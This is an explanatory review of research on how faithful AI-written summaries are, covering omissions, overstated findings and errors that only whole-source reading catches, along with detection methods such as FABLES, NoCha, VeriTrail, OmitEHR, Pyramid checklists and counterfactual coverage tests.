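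Some of the complaints reflect limits that newer models don't have. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, and one physician complained that it had covered just two notes. But the reviewers counted 27 such comments separately from the 46 omissions. In one of those omissions, the summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Other omissions may have been a matter of preference, since emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things and the tool gave both the same kind of summary. The five errors included one that could affect treatment. A cardiologist had described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, and the summary called it moderate.

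Other medical studies also find that omissions are common. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that tools that turn consultations into written notes omitted information more often than they invented or distorted it. They most often left out the patient's social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had described. In the pilot study *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40 percent of the patient histories GPT-4o drafted, and found 45 percent not thorough enough.

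Lin and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on longer sources. It summarised 25 hospital stays from a collection that averages about 580 sentences of notes per stay. For each stay, a program picked ten sentences that the summary seemed to have missed, and two clinicians reviewed them with access to the complete notes. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as omissions that mattered, a generous count because the two didn't have to agree. When they reviewed ten sentences per stay from a second program, the average by the same standard was 3.3. The summaries may have had other omissions, because the clinicians judged only the sentences the two programs picked.

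### Findings stated more broadly than the source states them

A summary of research can report a real result but still be unfaithful because it omits the limits on that result. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 during a twelve-week course. The sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure" would also cover women, younger men and longer courses, which the trial can't support. This kind of error is easy to miss because a reader who searches the source for "blood pressure" finds a passage that appears to confirm the sentence, and has to notice what the sentence leaves out.

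Summaries of legal and political documents are prone to the same error, because these documents contain many proposals, conditions and disputed claims. In one of Tang and colleagues' transcripts, a judge issued a ruling that could let students graduate even though they had failed, but the summary said that the judge had allowed it.

In *Faithful by Design*, Robert Williams (2026) looked for claims of this kind in summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a short record of each trial and wrote summaries of 150 to 200 words for doctors, patients or insurers. They were told to use only the record and to say when data was missing. One annotator scored 51 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, using 1 for a clear violation, 2 for a minor problem and 3 for fully faithful. The outputs scored lowest, with an average of 1.55, on avoiding claims that went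 beyond what the data supported. They averaged 2.29 on accuracy with numbers and 2.71 on balance between favourable and unfavourable results. Williams takes the balance score as a sign that the models made results look somewhat better than they were.

The score of 1.55 covers both invented and exaggerated claims, so it doesn't show how often a model only overstated a finding. With only one annotator, we also can't tell whether another would have been as strict. But one of the models dates from 2026, so if the annotator was even roughly right, newer models still go beyond the source, even in short summaries of a record with seven fields.

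### From errors per claim to errors per summary

Some of these studies count sentences and others count whole summaries, and the two kinds of rate can look very different even when the summaries are equally good. Suppose that each claim in a summary has a 2 percent chance of being false, and that an error in one claim makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given claim is right is 0.98. The chance that two claims are both right is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, and it shrinks with each further claim. If $p$ is the error rate per claim and $n$ the number of claims, then

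$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2 percent, this gives:

| Claims in the summary | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 23 | 37% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The summaries that Claude 3 Opus wrote for *FABLES* had 23 claims on average, and readers labelled about 2 percent of the claims unfaithful. If each claim independently had a 2 percent chance of being unfaithful, more than a third of summaries of that length would contain at least one unfaithful claim, and a summary with 35 claims would be more likely than not to contain one.

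The formula assumes that errors fall at random, and they may not. If 2 percent of claims are false and every summary has 20 claims, random errors would leave 33 percent of summaries with at least one error. In theory, the share could be as low as 2 percent if every claim in those summaries were false, or as high as 40 percent if no summary had more than one error.

Tang and colleagues counted errors both per sentence and per summary, so their figures can be used to test the formula. Their summaries averaged 2.7 sentences. For the main topics of interviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate of 8.8 percent per sentence should give errors in 22 percent of summaries, which matches what the linguists found. For meetings the formula gives 11 percent, which is also right. On marginal topics its estimate is too high. The five models' average error rate of 27.8 percent per sentence should give errors in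 58 percent of summaries, but the linguists found them in only 44 to 46 percent. Those errors were probably clustered in the same summaries, since a model with almost nothing to work with is likely to go wrong in more than one sentence.

Converting error rates per sentence into rates per document can also reconcile medical studies that seem to contradict each other. Asgari and colleagues reported in 2025 that 1.47 percent of sentences in AI-written clinical notes were hallucinated, while Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42 percent of summaries. *Faithful by Design* reports that clinicians in the Asgari study checked 12,999 sentences, and Kahl and colleagues report that these came from 450 notes, or about 29 sentences per note. If the errors were spread at random, about 35 percent of the notes would contain at least one hallucination. The clinicians rated 44 percent of the hallucinations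 as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, so about one note in six would contain a major hallucination.

### Comparing the domains

We can't tell from the published error rates whether summaries of meetings are more reliable than summaries of reports or patient records, because the studies differ in much more than the type of document summarized.

| Study | Source | Model | Unit | False content | Omissions |
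|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Interviews and meetings, main topics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sentences | 4–9% | Coverage score of 0.70–0.74, all topics |
| Lee and colleagues | Interviews and meetings | GPT-4 Turbo | Sentences and key facts | 7% | 36% of key facts |
| Lee and colleagues | Reports, biomedical articles and stories | GPT-4 Turbo | Sentences and key facts | 2% | 55% of key facts |
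| Williams and colleagues | Emergency notes | GPT-4 | Whole summaries | 42% hallucination, 10% inaccuracy | 47% of summaries |

Medical summaries have by far the highest reported percentages of false content, mostly because the studies count errors in different units. Rates per sentence and per claim also differ, because a sentence that makes three claims is wrong if any one of them is. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, nearly 6 percent of three-claim sentences contain an error.

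Omissions are even harder to compare. A study can report what share of a summary's claims are false, but there is no natural total to divide omissions by, because they aren't in the summary. Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one relevant omission, Lee and colleagues counted missing key facts, and Lin and colleagues counted confirmed omissions per summary. The same summary could be among the 47 percent that omit something relevant, lack 55 percent of the key facts and have five or six confirmed omissions.

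Comparisons within one study are safer, since the judges and the rules stay the same. Tang and colleagues found fewer errors in summaries of meetings than of interviews, at least for main topics. They suggest this is because interviews scatter the material on a topic more widely, so a model has to combine more remarks. For the longer texts in Lee and colleagues' study, 88 percent of summary sentences about conversations were faithful, averaged over the nine models, compared with 93 percent for written documents. But the summaries covered 45 percent of the key facts in conversations and 32 percent of those in documents. The documents may have been longer or denser, so it isn't clear that the difference comes from speech itself.

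Studies also differ on how AI summaries compare with those written by people. ASIC's employees easily outperformed Llama2-70B. But in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians who rated both found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the summaries written by other clinicians. They called only one of the 11 a hallucination. In that summary, a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In the record, the doctor raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug well, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet.

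## False claims that can only be caught by knowing the whole source

The summary of the diabetes prescription had the right drug and the right change of dose but gave the wrong reason. Reasons are harder to check than doses because a record usually gives a dose in one line, which a search will find, while the reason may be in another note, or a reader may have to work it out from several.

### Claims that no single passage settles

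Suppose the summary of the footbridge report makes the claims below. A reader can't check any of them against a single page of the report unless the inquiry stated the point outright.

| Claim in the summary | What it is about | What a reader must have read |
|---|---|---|
| The council kept the bridge open to save money. | Motive | Everything about the decision, including any other reasons for it |
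| The council's relationship with its engineer broke down. | A relationship over time | Their dealings from beginning to end |
| The council learned of the corrosion after renewing the maintenance contract. | Order of events | The date of the renewal and every earlier mention of corrosion |
| Most of the report deals with failures of management. | Theme or structure | The whole report |
| The council never replied to the engineer. | Something that didn't happen | The whole report |

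The last claim reverses the usual difficulty, because one letter is enough to refute it and only the whole report can confirm it.

A fairly specific claim can also be true without any single passage supporting it on its own. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare." One text mentions one of the 2020 acquisitions, a second mentions the other, and a third describes the company's strategy that year. The three texts together support the claim, but a reader who found only one of them might wrongly reject it.

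### What the rejected claims in *FABLES* were about

Readers marked 247 claims in *FABLES* as unfaithful. To analyse why, Kim and colleagues set aside 42 that needed clarification from the reader and sorted the other 205 by subject and by the reasoning needed to refute them. A claim could receive more than one label, so the percentages are shares of labels, not of claims.

| Subject of the claim | Share of errors | Refuted directly | Needed indirect reasoning |
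|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, place or relationship | 38.6 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Event | 31.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Cause or effect | 11.2 | 30.6 | 61.1 |
| Theme, setting or narrative style | 11.2 | 16.7 | 55.6 |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5 | 42.3 | 50.0 |

Across all subjects, 50.2 percent of the errors took indirect reasoning to refute, and 36.8 percent could be refuted directly. Refuting the rest depended on a subjective judgement or on information from outside the book.

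A direct refutation takes one step. For example, a summary of Emma Cline's *The Guest* put a gathering at Victor's house, but in the novel it is at Helen's. For an indirect refutation, the reader either combined several pieces of the book or rejected the claim because nothing in the book supported it. In a separate count, this lack of support accounted for 19.4 percent of the rejections.

The direct errors weren't all easy to find, either. In one summary, a character called Maggie has a brief affair with a doctor in Bangkok. Kim and colleagues classed the refutation as direct because the book states that the two are married. But a reader who looked up Bangkok and stopped before reaching the marriage could easily have accepted the claim. So a quick search would probably catch fewer than 36.8 percent of the errors.

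These figures don't show that models get states wrong more often than causes. Kim and colleagues sorted only the unfaithful claims, and the summaries may have contained more claims about states. The rows for causes and themes are also based on only 36 labels each. Errors about causes and themes are still plausibly harder to refute from one passage, because of what such claims assert.

### Two rejections, step by step

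According to a summary of R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, Athena's mother, Patricia Liu, discovers that June has sold Athena's manuscript and confronts her. A reader objected that Patricia never confronts June.

To reach that verdict without having read the novel, a checker would first have to split the claim into parts, because the sale could be real even if the confrontation isn't. They would then search for "Patricia", but that could miss scenes in which the narrator calls her Mrs Liu or Athena's mother. A confrontation might also take place by phone or come up later in someone else's account. Even if the checker found a scene in which the two women talk politely, the confrontation could come afterwards, so they would need to know every later scene that might involve Patricia to confirm that it never happens.

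The second example is a claim, from a summary of *The Guest*, that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that they have none. Jack comes from a wealthy home. The novel reveals little about Alex's background, but she clearly doesn't live a sheltered life like his.

A checker who looked up the scenes between Alex and Jack might see them growing closer and take that as support for the claim. The error is in "shared experiences", so the checker also has to learn how Jack grew up and how Alex lives. No passage describes Alex's past, so the checker has to infer what they can from her behaviour throughout the book. They also have to rule out a scene in which the two discover something in common. Each passage could fit the claim on its own, and the mismatch appears only when the checker compares them.

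Claims about causes often go wrong by linking two true details incorrectly. According to one summary, a character called Jade becomes curious about a house and its former residents because she finds a love story. A reader pointed out that a dream had made her curious. Checking only that Jade finds the love story and that she is curious about the house would not reveal this error.

### What readers said about finding evidence

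The readers in *FABLES* supplied quotations for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims, but doing so was not always easy. One reader complained that some sentences were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted. For a claim that a book was about the cases of a private investigator in Africa, this reader said, "I could recite the entire book." The reader who struggled to prove claims about themes gave the example "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism", and said such themes were more often implicit than explicit.

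For the rejected claims, Kim and colleagues compared each reader's explanation with the reader's quotations. The quotations covered every part of the explanation in a little over half of the cases and only some of it in about a third. In 8 percent, there were no quotations. When evidence was missing, it was usually because the reader had found nothing relevant to quote.

Quotations can remind readers of what they already know about a book, but even a complete set often wouldn't have convinced someone who didn't know it. The claims named people, while the quoted lines tended to use "he" or "she", and a reader would have had to copy a much longer passage to include the names. Kim and colleagues concluded that collecting self-contained evidence for every claim would be far harder and sometimes impossible.

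### True and false claims in pairs

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models judge claims about whole books. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024. Each pair contains a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. People who had read the book wrote the claims, though in about 30 percent of pairs a model supplied one of the two. The model being tested receives the full book and one claim at a time, and scores only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would earn 25 percent.

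The pairs expose verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. An example on the NoCha web page comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character named Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key opens, and in the false claim she can. She fails because the object is really the cure for a poisoning. One model rejected the true claim, writing that the key hadn't been in a particular wooden chest. It correctly didn't raise that objection to the false claim. If tested only on the false claim, the model would have seemed to understand the story.

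People who had read the books found the task easy. New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97.4 percent. If their mistakes fell at random, they would have judged both claims correctly in about 95 percent of pairs. GPT-4o, the best model, did so in 55.8 percent of pairs, and the other five commercial models did so in 34 to 49 percent. None of the models with freely downloadable weights did better than guessing.

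For 121 pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a person needs to judge the claims, and nearly half required the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues then compared the six commercial models on each group. They also ran GPT-4o on excerpts instead of the full text, using a keyword search program to pick 5 or 50 excerpts of about 285 words each. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

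| What the pair requires | Pairs | Six models, full book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| One continuous passage | 48 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 41.4 |

The excerpt columns show results for the method most like a person searching a source and reading the hits. With five excerpts, GPT-4o did no better than guessing on pairs that needed the whole book. With fifty, which averaged 17 percent of a book, it got 73.3 percent of pairs right when a sentence or two was enough to check them, and 41.4 percent of those that needed more. The lower score may be partly because the program ordered excerpts by relevance rather than by their place in the story.

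Only 15 pairs needed just a sentence or two, so the scores for that group could easily be off by ten points or more. The gap between passages and whole books in the first column is small enough to be chance. But the overall pattern fits the difficulties readers had in *FABLES*, and the search results are what we would expect if the evidence is spread across many places.

A checker may need information from a later chapter to judge a claim about an earlier one. In *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*, most of the passengers who aren't attending a writers' festival take a day trip to a gorge. Claude 3 Opus accepted the false claim that, because they had to stay for an event, none of the writers on the train went. It cited a passage about chairs set out for the festival. But Juliet, an accomplished writer, did go on the trip, and the reader learns later that the festival had invited her too.

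The other claim was true. In *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily Sparrow is pregnant when she disappears in 1966, and the father could be either of two men. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that the father was John because the book never says so explicitly. But Emily's baby, Laura, grows up to have a daughter, Annie, and late in the book John confesses to Annie that he is her grandfather. Anyone who checked only the chapters set in 1966 would have made the same mistake as the model.

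A brief search found no NoCha scores for models from 2025 or 2026. A mirrored copy of NoCha's project page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, mentions a November 2024 expansion with 164 pairs from 13 more books, but gives no results. Today's models may do much better, but a large context window is weak evidence that they do. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo could always find a sentence planted in a text of 128,000 tokens, yet GPT-4 Turbo got only 40.2 percent of NoCha pairs right. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) also warn that support for long inputs doesn't guarantee that more recent models handle them well.

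### How merging creates these errors

A model that summarises a book by hierarchical merging combines summaries of separate chunks without seeing the full text of those chunks together. One summary in *FABLES* said that Phillip Hardwicke, a wealthy businessman believed dead, was alive, but in the novel it is Bella Hardwicke who turns out to be alive. Kim and colleagues don't trace how this happened, but merging could easily cause such an error. The summary of an early chunk might say that people believe the businessman Phillip Hardwicke is dead, and the summary of a later one might say that "Hardwicke" is alive. Both summaries would be correct, but a model that has only these two can't tell that they refer to different people.

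Merging can also preserve a belief that the book later overturns. Kim and colleagues print all five summaries of Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals*. In Mixtral's, the heroine has lost her brother Forest to a war. In the other four, Forest is alive and has been fighting for the enemy, and GPT-4's summary presents his survival as a late twist. Mixtral received the book in small chunks, and the early ones may well have made him seem dead. In its summary, the heroine is also still searching for her "late brother", a contradiction that readers could notice without the book.

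Summaries can also put events in the wrong order. Readers commented on problems with chronology in about a third of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which received large chunks, and in 46 to 62 percent of those by the other three models. In one summary, a marriage proposal, a run through the city and the opening of a restaurant pop-up appeared in the wrong order. A reader who checks claims one at a time won't see the problem, because each claim can be faithful even when the order is wrong.

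### Tracing an error to the step that introduced it

Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research developed VeriTrail to find the step at which a false claim entered a summary. It requires every intermediate summary. A model takes a claim from the final summary, looks for relevant sentences in the summaries that were merged to create the final one, and checks whether they fully support the claim. It then does the same with the texts those summaries were based on, and continues down to the source. If a summary supports the claim but the text it was based on doesn't, the error probably arose when that summary was written.

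The marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* shows what such a trace would look like. The proposal appears in the final summary and in every summary below it, including that of the original chunk, but the passage in the novel doesn't support it, so the error comes from the first step. In the Hardwicke example imagined above, the claim would already lack support in the two chunk summaries, which are correct, so the error would come from the merge.

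To test the method, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 write new summaries of 22 of the *FABLES* books and kept all the intermediate text. People found that 14 percent of the 734 claims were not fully supported. With GPT-4o as the judge, VeriTrail caught 71 percent of these when it traced claims all the way back to the book, and 76 percent of its flags were correct. When it stopped at the first level that seemed not to support a claim, it caught 87 percent, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. These figures don't measure how often it correctly identified the step that introduced an error.

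VeriTrail still had trouble with claims that depend on the whole book. One summary described Emilia Hart's *Weyward* as the interconnected stories of three women, Altha, Violet and Kate. VeriTrail found the three stories but too little evidence that they were connected, so it wrongly rejected the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson explain that the links are subtle and scattered through the novel, so a single round of selecting sentences is unlikely to find them all.

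VeriTrail is therefore more useful to someone building a summarising tool than to someone who has only the finished summary. If a model summarised the source in one pass, there are no earlier steps to trace.

### Reports that revise their own findings

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested VeriTrail on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles. Among the errors they reviewed, they found none caused by failing to connect distant pieces of evidence, and they suggest this is because each article is self-contained. Missing context from a few lines away could still cause an error. In one case, the model rejected a true claim that Nike's unit sales of clothing had fallen by a high single-digit percentage in North America. It had selected the sentence with the figure, which referred only to a "region", but not the heading several lines above that identified the region as North America.

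Later chapters of a long report can change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose that on page 48 of the footbridge report, engineers who visited the site conclude that corroded bolts caused the collapse. On page 163, laboratory tests show that the bolts were still sound when the deck gave way, and the inquiry blames a cracked beam. A summary that blames corroded bolts is wrong, even though page 48 supports it.

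A reader who searches for "bolts" finds page 48, which supports the claim almost word for word, and could reasonably stop there. Checking the remaining hits might still miss the correction, since the laboratory may have written about "fixings" instead. The correction could also be partial. If the tests had shown that the bolts were weak but that the beam failed first, the summary would have presented one of several causes as the only one.

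In this case, reading the conclusion would probably expose the error with little effort, because an inquiry normally states its final view of the cause there. But it wouldn't help with a minor finding on page 48 that a footnote on page 120 withdraws.

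## Omissions and how they can be detected

Readers can check each claim in a summary against the source, but this won't necessarily show them what the summary left out. Suppose a summary of the footbridge report says that the council had the bridge inspected every March, that its engineer wrote to it about the deck, and that it later approved money for repairs. The report supports all three claims, but the summary is misleading because it omits the engineer's recommendation to close the bridge. A reader who doesn't know about that recommendation will think the council was more careful than it was.

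A summary of a long document leaves out almost all of its source. The books in *FABLES* were about 200 times as long as their summaries, so a missing sentence is usually missing for good reason. Lin and colleagues, who built OmitEHR to look for omissions in summaries of hospital records, therefore ask whether each source sentence is salient and, separately, whether the summary covers it. Only a sentence that is salient and not covered counts as an omission. If a summary of a footbridge report leaves out both the engineer's recommendation and the colour of the handrail, only the missing recommendation counts.

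### What readers of novels found missing

Kim and colleagues sorted the readers' general comments on the summaries by the problems and strengths they mentioned. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries that received each kind of comment. The summaries date from February 2024.

| Model | Omissions | Too little emphasis | Too much emphasis | Vague or generic | Praised as comprehensive |
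|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.4 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8 | 23.1 | 34.6 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6 | 38.5 | 30.8 | 38.5 | 15.4 |
| Mixtral | 65.4 | 34.6 | 46.2 | 38.5 | 34.6 |

A model's rate of unfaithful claims is a poor guide to how much it leaves out. Only 2 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims were labelled unfaithful, but readers noticed omissions in about half of its summaries. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims among the five models, yet readers complained of omissions no more often than they did with GPT-4.

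The missing material was often central to the plot. Depending on the model, 33.3 to 65.4 percent of summaries lacked key events, and 16.7 to 38.5 percent lacked significant details about characters, events or objects. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23.1 percent of their summaries.

For these figures, Kim and colleagues recorded only whether a comment mentioned a given kind of omission, because readers didn't list everything that was missing. A summary that lacked one event counts the same as one that lacked six. The task may also have encouraged complaints, since readers had to look for omissions, among other problems. GPT-4 Turbo's percentages for "omissions" and "comprehensive" add up to more than 100, so at least three of its 26 summaries drew both comments. Some readers therefore considered a summary comprehensive even though it left out something important.

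Some summaries gave too much space to the end of the book and too little to the beginning. Readers noticed this in at least 20 percent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. For Claude 3 Opus, this would account for nearly all the complaints about excessive emphasis in the table. Both models often received the whole book at once, and Wan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o suggest a similar weakness with long inputs. Readers spot-checking such a summary for omissions might do better to start with the opening chapters.

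### Checklists made from the source

A checklist makes the search for omissions more definite. Someone lists the facts a good summary should contain, and a person or a model ticks off those the summary includes. The result depends heavily on who wrote the list.

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed the Pyramid method, which makes the list from several people's summaries of the same material. People choose different facts, so no single summary can serve as the standard. Annotators look for pieces of content, none longer than a clause, that mean the same thing in different summaries, and weight each piece by the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans were accused of it (a weight of 4), and three dated the indictment to 1991 (a weight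 of 3).

The score compares a new summary with the best one possible at the same size:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i \times D_i}{\text{Max}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of human summaries, $D_i$ is the number of facts in the new summary that have weight $i$, and Max is the highest total weight possible for a summary with the same number of facts. Suppose two facts have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The best four-fact summary contains both of the heavier facts and any two of the others, for a total of 14. There are six ways to choose those two, so six different summaries share the top score. A summary with one fact of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores 0.79.

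The score measures how well a summary chooses facts, not how many it includes. A summary with a single fact would score a perfect 1 if that fact had the top weight. Someone checking for omissions would therefore want to look at the list itself to see which heavily weighted facts are missing.

With only a few human summaries, the weights depend on who wrote the summaries. One summary of a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a list made from three other people's summaries and 0.52 against a list made from nine. It had left out the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific, which had fairly low weights on the first list and high weights on the second. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that reliable scores require at least five human summaries, and the ones they used were only 100 words long. For a 200-page report, five people would first have to read and summarise the whole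 report.

*HighRES* (2019) does not use human summaries. Several people read the source and highlight what they consider important, up to a word limit. Other people then see the source with the highlights shown as a heat map, and judge whether the summary contains all the important information and nothing else. This takes less writing, but everyone who highlights still has to read the source.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo draft a list of key facts for each of their 225 texts. Each fact was a short sentence with a single piece of information and no more than two or three people, places or other entities. Three other models voted to remove some of the facts. Crowd workers then judged whether the remaining 2,673 were correct, relevant and significant, and kept 2,509 of them, or 94 percent.

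The workers could reject facts on GPT-4 Turbo's list, but a fact missing from the list could never count as an omission. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the nine models whose summaries Lee and colleagues tested, and it had the highest average coverage, at 66.3 percent. It may have been the best at finding key facts, but the method may also have favoured it, because a model probably tends to include in its summaries the same facts it would list as key.

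Deciding whether a summary covers a fact also takes judgement, because a summary can mention an event without its date or give a result without the reason for it. Annotators' agreement on coverage averaged 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, but only 0.43 for government reports.

Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that uses a checklist to help lawyers work on a single deposition summary. A model lists the deposition's key facts in self-contained sentences, each with the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony. The prototype then compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The lawyer sees the partial and missing facts, can click on a citation to read the testimony, and decides what to add. If the lawyer has two summaries of the same deposition, the screen shows which facts appear in both, in only one or in neither.

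The model chooses which facts to list, and the lawyer then decides which of those missing from the summary matter. The lawyer can take the case into account but never sees a fact that the model failed to list. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users add their own facts and mark some as vital. They report no trial with lawyers, so we can't tell whether the list helps lawyers find omissions or gives them too much to read.

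### Learning what matters from earlier summaries

Doctors have been summarising patients' stays for decades, so hospitals already have a large record of what doctors consider worth including. To train OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues used records of 5,000 internal medicine stays at one academic medical centre. These contained 2.9 million sentences of notes and, for each stay, the narrative a clinician had written for the discharge summary.

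First, GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes with the clinician's narrative and gave it one of three labels. In one example, the narrative says a patient's symptoms probably came from a flare-up of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, but could have come from pneumonia or a virus.

- A note that lists the same possible causes gets a 2, because the narrative includes its content directly.
- A note that the patient has chronic bronchiectasis and had been short of breath for three days gets a 1. It supports the narrative but adds details that the narrative doesn't have.
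- A note that all other systems were normal gets a 0, because nothing in the narrative depends on it.

About 6 percent of the sentences got a 2, 30 percent a 1 and 64 percent a 0.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict from the notes alone whether a sentence would get a 1 or a 2. It uses the wording of the sentence, its place in the record, how often it recurs and what surrounds it. Its prediction is the sentence's salience:

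$$f_{\text{sal}}(s_i \mid \mathcal{S}) = P(\ell_i > 0 \mid \mathcal{S})$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sentences in the notes, $s_i$ is one of them, and $\ell_i$ is its label. Salience here means the probability that a clinician's narrative would reflect the sentence.

When a model writes a new summary, $\hat{B}$, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes by salience and keeps the top $K$. Lin and colleagues set $K$ at 100. A larger model then checks each of the 100 against the summary, using the same three labels. The possible omissions are the ones that get a 0 for coverage:

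$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \}$$

Clinicians reviewed suggestions from two programs, one of them OmitEHR, for 25 hospital stays. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries and was also used to check whether they covered OmitEHR's top-ranked sentences. By this check, the summaries lacked a quarter of those sentences, or about 25 per stay, and the clinicians saw the ten most salient of the missing ones. The other program worked the same way, except that it used GPT-5-mini to assess the importance of every sentence.

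| Clinicians' verdicts | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Stays with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage over GPT-5-mini came from suggestions further down the list. At least one clinician confirmed OmitEHR's first suggestion in 48 percent of hospital stays, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5-mini's. By the tenth suggestion, GPT-5-mini's were much weaker, while OmitEHR's were still often right.

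Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because finding out would have required clinicians to review all the notes. The limit of 100 sentences probably caused some misses, since on average the top 100 included only 52 percent of the sentences labeled salient. The clinicians, who hadn't treated the patients, read a model-written note explaining the background of each suggestion. The note included no verdict, but it may have made some suggestions seem more important than they were. The evaluation included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so it couldn't measure how often the clinicians would confirm an omission that wasn't there.

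### How well the labels match clinicians' judgement

OmitEHR learned from labels that GPT-5-mini assigned, so it could have learned from errors in those labels. To check them, two clinicians labelled 300 sentences without seeing GPT-5-mini's answers. Lin and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a difference of one label as less serious than a difference of two. Kappa was 0.65 between the two clinicians, and 0.45 and 0.41 between GPT-5-mini and each clinician.

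That is only moderate agreement, though some cases were hard for everyone. A third annotator reviewed the 58 sentences on which the two clinicians had agreed with each other but not with GPT-5-mini, and sided with GPT-5-mini on 26 of them. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that most disputed sentences are borderline. That is plausible, but the clinicians disagreed with each other most often about whether a sentence deserved a 0 or a 1, and OmitEHR's definition of salience depends on that distinction.

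The labels also affect OmitEHR's score in the study's larger test, on 750 stays. The test measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen non-salient one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. OmitEHR scored 0.828, while GPT-5-mini, asked directly how likely a doctor was to include each sentence, scored 0.806.

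But that test used GPT-5-mini's labels as the correct answers, and OmitEHR had learned to predict labels of that kind. On the 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, OmitEHR scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini 0.857, a difference that could be due to chance with so few sentences. The main evidence for learning salience from past summaries is therefore the 25 stays in which clinicians judged the omissions themselves.

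### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests coverage by changing one fact in the source and checking whether the summary becomes less likely. In one example, a speaker at a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. If the source is changed to "two thirds", a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" should become less likely, while one that says only "a large share" should remain about as likely as before.

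A language model can measure the fit because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method gives it the source and a finished summary, and records the probability it assigns to each token of the summary in turn. The average of the logarithms is the summary's score:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

$X$ is the source, $S$ is the summary, $T$ is its number of tokens, and $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the one in question. Dividing by $T$ keeps long summaries from scoring lower just because they are long. The method then repeats the calculation with the altered source, $X_{\text{CF}}$, and takes the difference:

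$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X_{\text{CF}})$$

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and little or no drop suggests that it doesn't. The result depends on the replacement, so the full version averages the drop over up to three replacements, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".

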